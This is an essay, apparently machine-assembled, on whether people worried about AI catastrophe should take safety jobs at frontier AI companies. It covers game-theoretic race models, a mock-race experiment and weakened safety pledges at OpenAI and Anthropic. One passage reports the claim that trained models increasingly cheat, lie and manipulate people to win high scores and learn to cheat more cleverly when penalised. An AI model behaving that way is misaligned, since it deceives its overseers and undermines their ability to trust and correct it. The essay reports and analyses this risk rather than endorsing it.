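# Working on safety at an AI company that is in a race: how the harm of racing weighs against the good of the job

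## The choice and the terms it is argued in

People who fear that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe often take jobs at the companies that build it, hoping to make it safer. Others who share the fear think they should stay away. A researcher who believes that AI could kill everyone might have two job offers. One is from a frontier AI company (one that builds the most capable general AI models), such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. She would do alignment research there, which means finding ways to make an AI system pursue what its developers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. The other offer is from an outside evaluator, a nonprofit such as METR or Apollo Research that tests the companies' models for dangerous abilities.

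The company can give her advantages that the evaluator mostly cannot. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, lists stronger models to experiment on, more computing power, more information and stronger collaborators. But the company is competing to build more powerful models, and a researcher who makes its models more reliable makes them easier to sell. At the evaluator she would probably earn less and have access to less information, but she would keep her independence. That can be hard to recover because, as 80,000 Hours warns, governments and third-party evaluators may be wary of someone who has worked at such a company, especially if she still owns part of it.

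Carlsmith made this kind of choice when he left a grant-making foundation for a job helping to design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He explains his reasons in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*.

### What the companies do, and the jobs in them

A frontier model starts out as a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, engineers run huge amounts of text through the network and adjust the weights until it predicts well what comes next. In post-training, they train the model further on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. This turns a text predictor into something that can hold a conversation, write software or operate a computer. The company sells access to the model and uses the income, along with investors'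 money, to build a bigger one.

80,000 Hours thinks pretraining jobs probably do the most to bring powerful AI closer, because greater scale has driven much of the progress so far. It rates post-training lower, but notes that better products attract the investment behind the next model. The ranking is from summer 2024 and is probably dated, since reinforcement learning has become a main source of new abilities. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) gives reinforcement learning as one reason a model's pretraining score is only a rough guide to the harm the model can do. He joined Anthropic in October 2024 to do reinforcement learning research and later led a team that built research infrastructure.

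Alignment staff try to make models behave as intended. Other researchers work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network, or on how a model could do damage. Security staff keep outsiders from stealing the weights, because anyone who has them can run the model. Policy staff write the company's internal rules for releasing models safely and deal with governments.

80,000 Hours recommends alignment, security and policy jobs, but has a reservation about companies' dealings with governments, in which they help write the rules for themselves and their competitors. That reservation has some merit. According to Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Anthropic had been circulating a draft federal law under which a government order to stop a dangerous AI project would lapse after 45 days unless officials proved their whole case again. Someone who joined the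 policy team to reduce risk could have ended up defending that draft.

The remaining jobs are in product, sales, marketing, communications, fundraising, personnel and operations. Together with the research jobs that make models more powerful, they make up the vast majority of jobs at the company, and their main effect is to help it succeed. 80,000 Hours advises against them unless the applicant has great confidence in the company's leadership. It has also heard of companies suggesting that applicants for risk-reducing jobs try out for other roles instead, so our researcher should check what work she would be doing before she signs.

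### Why some staff fear what they build

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, and that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him alongside Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

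The fear comes partly from how models are trained. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that current methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Christiano, who sits on the board of the foundation connected with OpenAI but speaks only for himself, thinks the chance of an AI takeover is about even if the world builds AI as fast and as easily as it can.

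Nobody can measure such a probability, and the two figures are estimates of different things. Hubinger's covers the next ten years, while Christiano's assumes that nobody holds back. Some people also suspect that the warnings are for show. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios, points to technology companies' long habit of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. That habit is a good reason to distrust a company's promises about regulation, but a weaker reason to doubt that Hubinger means what he wrote.

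The dilemma arises only for someone who roughly shares his view, because a person who thinks the danger is near zero has an ordinary career decision to make.

### Race, acceleration, capabilities work, safety work

In this debate, a race is a competition in which each developer gains by being first and can move faster by taking fewer precautions. Car makers compete hard, but skipping crash tests saves a car maker no time if the law then keeps the car off the road. AI companies have more freedom to skip precautions. According to Rodriguez's *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, every week that a company holds back gives its rivals a chance to release a better model and win over customers, investors and the best researchers. The companies may all agree that a slowdown would be safer, but none wants to slow down first.

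Acceleration means bringing forward the date at which dangerously capable AI exists. A company can gain on its rivals without moving that date much, because they all draw on the same limited supply of chips, engineers and money. It can also bring the date forward if its success spurs its rivals on or its ideas leak. 80,000 Hours mentions both possibilities and does not choose between them.

Acceleration is not harmful by definition, either. The case against it is that it leaves the world less time to find safeguards. But computing power keeps growing while research is held back, so a delay now could make progress more sudden later, when the systems are closer to being dangerous. 80,000 Hours takes the counterargument seriously but still regards lost time as a big reason to avoid most jobs at these companies.

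The main effect of capabilities work is to make AI systems more powerful or useful. Safety work is meant to lower the chance that AI systems cause catastrophe, and it includes alignment research, testing, security and company policy. A single project can be both, because capabilities work is defined by its effect and safety work by its intention. In the first version of its review, 80,000 Hours called the distinction "extremely fuzzy" and conceded a somewhat poor record of predicting which research would help safety.

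A safety-motivated employee is anyone who takes or keeps a job at a frontier AI company mainly to reduce catastrophic risk, whatever the job title. The researcher would be one if she accepted, and so would someone who joined a pretraining team hoping to have a say in the company's decisions later.

### Three questions that people run together

The question of net harm is about the company as a whole, and is roughly whether the world would be safer if it did not exist. Zarkesh left Anthropic in part because he was no longer confident of the answer. He believes the company sped up the race considerably by advancing the frontier itself and by adding to the pressure on OpenAI and Google. He weighs this against its alignment research, its precedents on safety and transparency, and its work with politicians on regulation, and finds the net effect hard to justify.

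Whether this person's job does net harm is a separate question from whether the company does. 80,000 Hours holds that someone in a post aimed at a specific risk can reduce that risk even if her employer makes the world more dangerous overall. Its clearest example is security, since protecting a powerful model from theft is probably good however responsible the company is. The value of doing the company's communications, by contrast, depends on how responsible the company is. A responsible company can also employ someone whose particular project turns out to be a mistake. The effect of taking the job also depends on what would happen otherwise, including whether someone else would do the same work and how much good the researcher could have done at the evaluator.

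Zarkesh ran infrastructure for Anthropic's research, so his doubts about the company applied almost directly to his own job. Someone in alignment may judge the two differently. The researcher has reason to look hard at the offer because of his doubts, but she could accept all of them and still conclude that her own work there would reduce the risk.

It might be wrong to do a job that causes serious harm even if one thinks the job is good on balance. 80,000 Hours raised this possibility in 2023, but found it "really unclear" how it applies to jobs that advance AI capabilities, partly because many moral views treat failing to prevent a catastrophe as about as bad as causing one. It guessed that it may sometimes recommend such jobs, and said that it could easily change its mind.

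The researcher might therefore think that the company is harmful but her job there would be useful, and still decline the job on principle. Or she might think that the company is good overall, see nothing wrong with joining it, and decline because the evaluator needs her more.

### From the 2023 review to the dispute of 2026

The first version of the 80,000 Hours review appeared in June 2023 with the verdict "it's complicated". 80,000 Hours thought that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic seemed reasonably inclined towards safety, and it told people early in their careers that the skills and contacts they gained would usually matter more than any direct effect of their work. It judged that broadly advancing AI capabilities was probably harmful, but that many jobs that did so, especially junior ones, would not be. It had also asked 22 well-informed people whether someone who wants to prevent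 an AI catastrophe should be open to such jobs, and the eleven who replied disagreed with each other.

Some people in the field thought this far too lenient. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* reproduces a complaint to the organisation's staff about its job board, which listed positions at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety. The complaint was that OpenAI's push for scale had led Google and others to copy it and compete, and that Anthropic seemed to be going the same way.

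80,000 Hours kept its verdict in the August 2024 revision but expressed much more concern. Since the previous version, OpenAI's board had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who regained control after employees threatened to leave, and several senior members of the company's "superalignment" team had resigned, citing a lack of support. 80,000 Hours now wrote that the overwhelming majority of jobs at frontier AI companies seem likely to accelerate progress towards the systems it fears. It endorsed avoiding work that has acceleration as a primary effect as a rule of thumb, though it does not think the rule is always decisive. It still says that a job at one of these companies is the best thing some readers could do, but that some of the jobs might be extremely harmful.

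This does not settle the matter for the researcher, because 80,000 Hours recommends both kinds of job she has been offered. It would advise her to judge the company by its spending more than its announcements, to keep friends outside the company, and to be ready to quit.

The review also discloses a tie to Anthropic. It refers readers to an article by Holden Karnofsky on what AI companies can do to reduce risk. A footnote explains that Karnofsky cofounded Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, and is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, who owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Coefficient Giving is the new name of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that Carlsmith left, and Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic too. So the best-known advice on the question comes from a small circle in which advisers, funders and employers know one another well. These ties don't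 show that anyone softened the verdict, which grew harsher between 2023 and 2024.

By autumn 2026, people inside the companies were having this argument in public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, and that key colleagues who stayed endorsed his warning. Hubinger was among them. The two men may disagree less than their choices suggest, since Coxon had worked on pretraining, according to Sharma and Monalisa in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, and Hubinger works on alignment.

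Zarkesh published his letter on 26 November. Although he criticises Anthropic, he credits it with some recent sacrifices: letting in outside evaluators, delaying its next frontier pretraining run and moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work.

The careers advice grew more urgent over the same months. In October, in a piece published by 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin told staff at AI companies to ask whether their current project is their best chance to delay recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, or to keep it from going badly, and to move immediately if it isn't. In November he called on staff to object loudly and sometimes to quit and speak out. At the end of that month, Rodriguez wrote in *It's still up to us in 2027* that she would no longer hedge when people ask her whether to switch to AI safety. She is asking people to work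 on the problem at all, and either of the researcher's offers would satisfy that. 80,000 Hours still lists August 2024 as the last update to its review of company jobs.

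## How competition can make developers less careful: models and an experiment

Much of the case against the company job depends on the claim that a developer with rivals close behind takes fewer precautions than it otherwise would. Nobody can test this by rerunning the AI race with fewer companies, so researchers have built small mathematical models of a race, and two researchers have paid volunteers to play a simplified version. Although the models can't predict the real chance of a disaster, they can show what a set of assumptions implies, including whether an extra worker at the leading company and one at the second-place company would change the risk in opposite directions.

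### A race in which caution costs progress

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability c, its skill at building AI, is a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so any increase in safety lowers the score by the same amount. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

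A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill, µ, determines how much skill counts compared with recklessness, because a team can gain at most 1 point by dropping all its precautions. If µ is large, the teams usually differ so much in skill that skipping precautions rarely changes who wins.

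Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. This can happen because a developer can know its staff and budget without knowing how hard powerful AI will be to build. The teams then have no reason to behave differently, so they all choose the same s and each has a 1/n chance of winning.

Now let one team shave a tiny amount ε off its safety. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it on average, while a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so coming first instead of losing is worth the difference, se. The expected gain is therefore εse/µ. But in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway, its AI is now more dangerous by ε, and that costs it ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain no longer exceeds the cost:

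se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

If µ is at least e × n, the teams choose complete safety in a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. With µ = e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2, and the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose 1/5, and the risk is 80%. A team with four rivals will probably lose whatever it does, so it has less to fear from making its own AI dangerous.

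The reasoning changes when everyone knows everyone's capability. Call the leader's advantage over the runner-up Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by dropping its own safety below s − Δ, which leaves its AI with slightly less than an s − Δ chance of working. If it holds back, the leader wins, and the runner-up values that at s(1 − e). Overtaking doesn't pay as long as s − Δ is no greater than s(1 − e), which is the same as saying that s is no greater than Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without tempting the runner-up, so it chooses

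s = Δ/e

or complete safety if its lead is at least as large as e. When µ = 1, the average gap between the top two is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five. At full enmity that makes the average risk 67% and 83%.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the case in which each team knows only its own capability. With µ = 1, their formulas give these average risks of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
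|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams and fewer teams both make the race safer in every row. Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close, has a particular reason to cut corners.

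The result about information depends heavily on the rule that the highest score always wins, however small the margin. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) let luck play a part, so that a small lead only improves the odds. Publishing everyone's capability is then usually safer than having each side know only its own, because competitors who discover that they are far apart in capability ease off. Publishing is more dangerous only when a small lead nearly guarantees victory. They also dropped the assumption that only the winner's AI can do damage. The more harm the loser's AI can do, the more dangerous the race becomes, partly because the loser is likely to be a weaker developer that has taken fewer precautions.

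A mistaken belief about a rival can also do harm. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the first atomic bomb. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, but the American government didn't know how far Germany had got and put development first.

### Helping the leader and helping the runner-up

Armstrong and colleagues wrote about teams, not employees, so applying their model to one person's job is an inference. When everyone's capability is public, e = 1, and the leader is 0.30 ahead, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.30 and the risk of disaster is 70%.

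Suppose the researcher would add 0.01 to the capability of whichever company hired her. If she joins the leader, its lead grows to 0.31 and the risk falls to 69%. If she joins the runner-up, the lead shrinks to 0.29 and the risk rises to 71%. She does not change the risk if she joins the third-place company and it stays third, or if her ideas leak and every company gains the same 0.01, because the gap between the top two stays the same.

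Her choice matters more when the rivals are less hostile. At e = 0.5, a lead of 0.30 lets the leader choose a safety level of 0.60, so the risk is only 40%. But each 0.01 she adds now changes the risk by two percentage points.

This example is a problem for the 80,000 Hours rule of thumb against work that mainly accelerates AI, because her work is purely on capabilities and yet lowers the risk when she does it at the leading company. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, comes to a similar conclusion about a reasonable developer that is short of time. Better capabilities can lead such a developer to spend more on safety, though the benefit shrinks if the advance spreads to its rivals.

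But the Armstrong model doesn't include time, so acceleration can't do any harm in it. A discovery that brought every company a year closer to dangerous AI would count as neutral. The 69% therefore leaves out lost time, even if that is the main harm these jobs do. The leader in the model also turns all of its extra lead into caution, until it reaches full safety, but a real company might use a bigger lead to get further ahead.

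A closer race may be more or less dangerous, depending on how hostile the rivals are and how capable the weaker one is. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can either deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the two are only moderately hostile, or the weaker state is very weak, it doesn't use a risky version unless it catches up. A close race is then more dangerous, as in the Armstrong model. But if they are bitter rivals and the weaker state is fairly capable, it will risk using an unsafe version to avoid losing, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. In that situation, the researcher might lower the risk by joining the developer that is behind.

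A safety researcher might try to avoid the problem by choosing the company that cares most about safety, wherever it stands in the race. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies a similar case, subsidies for the more safety-conscious competitor. It finds that these subsidies do not reliably reduce risk unless that competitor is much more careful than its rivals, and even then the result depends on how "safety-conscious" is defined. A talented employee is like a subsidy in that she adds to what the company can do, while the company decides how much of that gain to use for caution. So if an employer is only slightly more careful than its rivals, that is a weak reason to help it compete.

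### When developers spend cheaper safety on speed

The most serious omission for the researcher's purposes is safety work itself. In the Armstrong model, each unit of safety gained means a unit of capability lost. Alignment researchers hope to reduce that loss, so that a company can make its AI safer with less delay.

Their formula extends to this case, although they didn't extend it. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.30, the risk was 70%. If a new technique halves how much a given level of safety slows every team, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.60, and the risk falls to 40%. That change in risk is far larger than the one the researcher made by adding 0.01 to a team's capability.

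Now suppose the technique instead makes every system safer by 0.10 without slowing any team down, but a team can trade that extra safety for an equal amount of speed. The leader is still only 0.30 ahead. If it kept the extra safety, the runner-up could trade its own for speed and overtake. So the leader makes the trade too, which returns its safety level to 0.30 and the risk to 70%. If teams couldn't make this trade, the leader would keep the extra safety and the risk would fall to 60%.

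The safety-performance tradeoff is the choice between a safer system and a more capable one. Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe built a model of it in which developers can respond to a breakthrough in alignment by taking more risk, which economists call risk compensation. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* explains the model, which the group and Trager turned into an interactive tool. A cyclist with a helmet may ride a little faster, but usually not fast enough to cancel the helmet's benefit. Competition between developers can push them to take so much extra risk that the breakthrough's whole safety benefit is lost.

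The effect of a safety breakthrough depends on whether developers were already holding back. If a company could build a more powerful system today but thinks it too dangerous, a technique that makes safety easier to achieve makes that system acceptable, and the company builds it. If the company is already at the "performance boundary", going about as fast as it can, it can't respond by speeding up, so it keeps the extra safety. A small breakthrough can therefore fail to lower the risk, while a large enough one brings companies to the boundary, after which any further improvement lowers the risk.

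In this model, alignment research can do the most good at reckless companies. Companies that are already fairly careful have more room to speed up when caution becomes easier, so only the largest improvements are sure to make them safer. In an extreme case, a breakthrough raises the total risk, but Modeling Cooperation thinks the assumptions this requires are unlikely to hold in practice.

*Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out a simple model of how safety improvements can lead developers to take more risks, and leaves open whether the effect is large or small for AI. One commenter saw no meaningful restraint among AI developers and thought there might never be any. If so, safety work can't make them less careful, and its benefits aren't offset. Anthropic's delay of its next frontier pretraining run, which Zarkesh mentions in his letter, makes this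 view harder to defend, because it is the kind of restraint that a safety breakthrough might end. But one delayed run is much less restraint than a company would show if it set its whole pace by the risk.

To offset a safety improvement completely, a company has to notice that the danger has fallen, have a faster option ready, and be free to take it. Modeling Cooperation lists the absence of regulation among the things that make risk compensation worse. If a law capped the risk a developer could take, better safety techniques would help companies comply sooner and would no longer give them a reason to abandon caution they had chosen voluntarily. The researcher's alignment work could therefore be worth more under such a law.

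The authors also assumed that a safety improvement doesn't help anyone build more powerful systems than before. This matters for her because, if it does help, companies that could go no faster can accelerate again, although Modeling Cooperation expects a smaller offset than when companies are far from the boundary.

### Repeated races and shared ruin

In the Armstrong model, each team makes one choice. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) spreads the race over many rounds. In each round, a developer either works safely or works unsafely and moves faster, but an unsafe developer may suffer a setback that wipes out its winnings. Over time, the developers copy whichever strategies bring the largest winnings.

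When the finish is near and the prize is large, the outcome depends on the speed gained and the chance of a setback. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast and everyone works that way, they earn the prize 1.5 times as quickly but keep it only if they escape a setback. Safety is better for all of them once 1.5 × (1 − risk) is less than 1, which happens when the risk passes 33%. But an unsafe developer racing a safe one takes the whole prize, which two safe developers would have shared. This incentive keeps unsafe work common until the risk reaches 78%. Between 33% and 78%, unsafe work takes over even though all the developers would do better if they all worked safely. This is close to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cutting corners although both would gain more if neither did. Karnofsky denies that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma.

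When the finish is a long way off, careful strategies do better, because developers depend more on what they earn in each round and a setback would take those earnings too. This suggests that someone who brings the finish closer, besides reducing the time for research, may also move the race into the stage where developers gain by cutting corners. Han and colleagues don't draw that conclusion about individual workers, but it fits how their model treats the length of the race.

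Below 33%, they conclude that unsafe development is better for everyone and that regulating it would do harm. That conclusion is hard to accept for a technology that could kill people who aren't in the race. Their results held when they tested a version in which the racers share the damage from a setback. But they measure social welfare by the developers' average payoff, which would hardly change if a disaster fell on everybody else.

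In the model in Tan (2026), *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which first appeared in December 2025, the disaster harms winner and loser alike. The two rational players still don't hold back, even when the disaster is severe.

Suppose that an AI has an 80% chance of being aligned, that deploying it lowers the deployer's payoff by 10, and that a disaster would lower each player's payoff by 1,000. The player who deploys first gets the full value of an aligned AI, V. Its expected payoff is 0.8V − 200 − 10, where the 200 is the 20% chance of losing 1,000. If it waits and the rival deploys, it gets nothing and still faces the same danger, so its expected payoff is −200. The 200 is in both payoffs, so it doesn't affect the choice. The player deploys whenever 0.8V is more than 10, which means whenever V is above 12.5.

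But deploying is worth the risk in its own right only if V is above 262.5. When V is between 12.5 and 262.5, a range Tan calls the suicide region, each player rushes to deploy an AI from which it expects to lose. If the disaster would cause a loss of 2,000 instead, the region extends to 512.5, and the players deploy as quickly as before.

The cancellation works only if each player believes that waiting won't make disaster less likely, because its rival will deploy anyway with the same chance of disaster. In the Armstrong model, fear of disaster does hold the runner-up back, because it can overtake the leader only with a more dangerous system. Tan accepts that fear can also restrain players before a race begins, and cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable when the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. His result therefore describes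 competitors who have given up on stopping each other, and it can't establish that AI companies have done so.

Tan also lets a player believe that it is more careful than its rival. Suppose the player thinks it has an 80% chance of building an aligned AI and its rival has a 75% chance. If a disaster costs 1,000, beating the rival is worth an extra 50, which is five times the cost of deployment, so the player would deploy even an AI that earned nothing. Tan calls the extra 50 the saviour premium, and it grows with the player's fear of disaster.

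If the belief is true and the rival is about to deploy, going first makes the world safer. The danger is that both players hold the belief and each hurries to protect the world from the other. Tan notes that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified moving fast in roughly this way, though they can't all be the most careful. A safety-motivated employee who picks a company because its rivals are worse is relying on the same belief, and she has the same reason to check it.

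### A mock race with paid volunteers

All these models assume that developers calculate well and care about little besides winning and avoiding disaster. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online and asked each to play a company competing against one other company. Their main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

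In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe without seeing the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also had a higher immediate payoff of 2.4 units against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that it had a 20% chance of ending each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

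A winner could still leave with nothing from the race. The chance of this grew with the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had played Unsafe in half the rounds would have a 30% chance of leaving with nothing.

The expected payoffs, calculated from these rules, show why players are tempted to choose Unsafe. Over nine rounds, two players in the 90% group who always choose Safe can expect 59 units each, and two who always choose Unsafe can expect about 7 each. But a player who chooses Unsafe just once against a rival who always chooses Safe wins the whole prize with only a 10% risk of a setback, which is worth about 99 units.

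Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main predictions, putting them on record before collecting the data. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a person's taste for gambling, measured by a separate choice between lotteries, to predict Unsafe play. But from the second round on, players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time, and their lottery choices did not predict how they played.

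The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how the first players behaved. Its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time, so people may respond to the danger when it becomes very small. But 67 of the 97 people in that group came from South Africa, compared with 24 of 105 in the 60% group. Once they adjusted for nationality and other characteristics, the researchers found that the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

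An exploratory analysis, which looked for patterns the researchers had not predicted, found that people were more likely to play Unsafe just after their rival had done so. In the fullest versions of the analysis, a rival's Unsafe move nearly doubled the odds that someone who had just played Safe would play Unsafe next. Players who started with an Unsafe move also tended to make more of them later, though that link was weaker.

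The effect of the rival's move fits the idea of a race to the bottom, but it may arise partly because some pairs played Unsafe more than others. The preregistered analysis allows for this by giving each pair its own baseline, and its estimate is less than half as large and just misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating the link as cause and effect, since each choice depends on everything that has happened in the race so far.

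The evidence on falling behind is even weaker, despite the paper's title. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often after a round in which both had played Safe, but this result is statistically significant only when the analysis also accounts for each player's first move (p = 0.048, versus p = 0.113 without it). After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimated effect of being behind is reversed. These results don't justify concluding that being in second place will make a company less careful.

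The experiment had no version without a rival, so it cannot show how careful the same people would have been alone. Unlike companies, the participants had only a few pounds at stake for about twenty minutes, with no staff who might resign, no regulators and no reputation to protect. AI systems aren't convincing substitutes for the human participants. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game and found that different models responded to rivals in different ways. Models that could recite the rules sometimes lost track of the state of the race.

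The volunteers also risked only their own winnings, and only if they won or tied. A player who fell behind could keep choosing Unsafe at no extra risk unless they caught up. In the race that worries the researcher, an unsafe system could kill the competitors and everyone else. People might be more careful if their choices could hurt strangers, or they might reason like Tan's players and decide that holding back is pointless when someone else is about to take the same risk.

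## Whether competition has reduced safety at the AI companies

Models and mock races can show how competition might make a developer careless. To show that it has done so at a real company, someone would need evidence that the company weakened a safeguard or never provided one it had promised. They would also need evidence that the company would have kept or provided the safeguard if its rivals had been less close, and that it acted because of those rivals rather than because it had changed its mind about what works or its leaders had quarreled. The company's own explanation isn't enough, because a company can blame its rivals when it drops a promise it would have dropped anyway.

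Cases that suggest competition has not reduced safety need the same caution. If a company stops training a model for two weeks, it was able to pause despite competition, but it might have stopped for longer without rivals.

### The computing power OpenAI promised its superalignment team

In 2023 OpenAI set up its superalignment team to find ways to control superintelligence, and publicly promised it 20% of the computing power the company then had. About six people who knew how the team worked told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never kept the promise. They said OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for the chips used to train and run AI models. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold it into its broader research.

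It is harder to say how far OpenAI fell short. One person, whose account Quartz repeated, said the company never settled whether it meant 20% or 5% in each of the four years. If it meant 5%, the team could have received far less than 20% in any one year and still have got everything OpenAI promised, though the people who spoke to Fortune clearly didn't think it had.

The evidence about rivalry is weaker. When Leike left, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). OpenAI competes through its products, so his complaint fits the claim that the race was to blame. But a company with no rivals would also want to sell products and have to ration scarce chips. The team may also have lost the protection of Sutskever, who Goldman notes seemed to disappear after Altman returned as chief executive. A team whose leader has lost influence is likely to lose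 arguments about chips.

There is fairly good evidence that OpenAI failed to provide a safeguard it had promised, but only suggestive evidence that competition was the reason. Either way, the researcher with the alignment offer can ask how much computing power her future team used last month and who decides on its requests for more.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's case offers stronger evidence that competition was the cause, because the company itself cited its competitors. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for catastrophic risk, dates from September 2023. The original version set out the safeguards required at each level of dangerous ability. If Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling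 Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described this as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without such safeguards.

Anthropic dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026. According to GovAI, it mainly justified this by pointing to a collective action problem, in which the danger depends on what every frontier developer does and Anthropic would fall behind if it slowed down. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) instead contains recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, regular risk reports with provision for outside review, and an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors". The appendix remains in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) described the change as a move from a unilateral pause to a mere "consideration"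 of pausing that depends on competitors.

This is about as close as a company's public documents are likely to come to admitting that competition weakened a safeguard. It is unclear whether Anthropic would have kept the pledge without rivals. It already had them in 2023, when it made the promise, but the dangerous abilities that would have triggered a pause were further away then, so the promise was easy to make. By 2026 a pause had become more likely, and a company with no competitors might also have been unwilling to accept one. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also attributes the change to what it learned about the policy's shortcomings in two years of using it.

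In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi takes the new version of the policy to mean that Anthropic has basically given up hard commitments and will release a model whenever it persuades itself that the benefits exceed the risks. He credits the company for saying so before it had to break its old promise. He also suggests that Anthropic may already have been making decisions this way. If so, the new version changed the company's behaviour less than the new wording implies, and people outside the company had been relying on a weaker constraint than they thought.

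### OpenAI's clause about rivals, and shorter testing

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also sets levels of dangerous ability. When a model reaches the High level, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. At the Critical level, OpenAI also needs them during development. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

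OpenAI set four conditions for making the adjustment. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "more protective", presumably than the rival's.

The clause has some merit, because OpenAI prevents less harm by withholding a dangerous ability once another company sells it. But if every developer reserves the same right to relax its safeguards, the least careful one determines how far the others may go. OpenAI's conditions would keep its safeguards stricter than that developer's, but not necessarily close to its original standard. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after OpenAI announced it.

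The clause permits OpenAI to weaken its safeguards, but that isn't evidence that it has done so. OpenAI's own terms require it to announce any adjustment, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers object to how much discretion the clause gives OpenAI, not to an occasion when OpenAI used it. Even if no rival has behaved badly, OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendations of its internal Safety Advisory Group, subject to oversight by a committee of the board.

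Reports of shortened testing are even weaker evidence. The Decoder notes that OpenAI's new framework came shortly after reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since the release of GPT-4. But the framework relies on automated tests supplemented by in-depth reviews, and automation can save time without missing more problems. A finding in the *AI Safety Index* is harder to explain away. OpenAI indicated that outsiders finished testing its models only after a period of broad use inside the company. This is a gap in safety because a model can do damage before its public release, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI was hurrying to beat a competitor.

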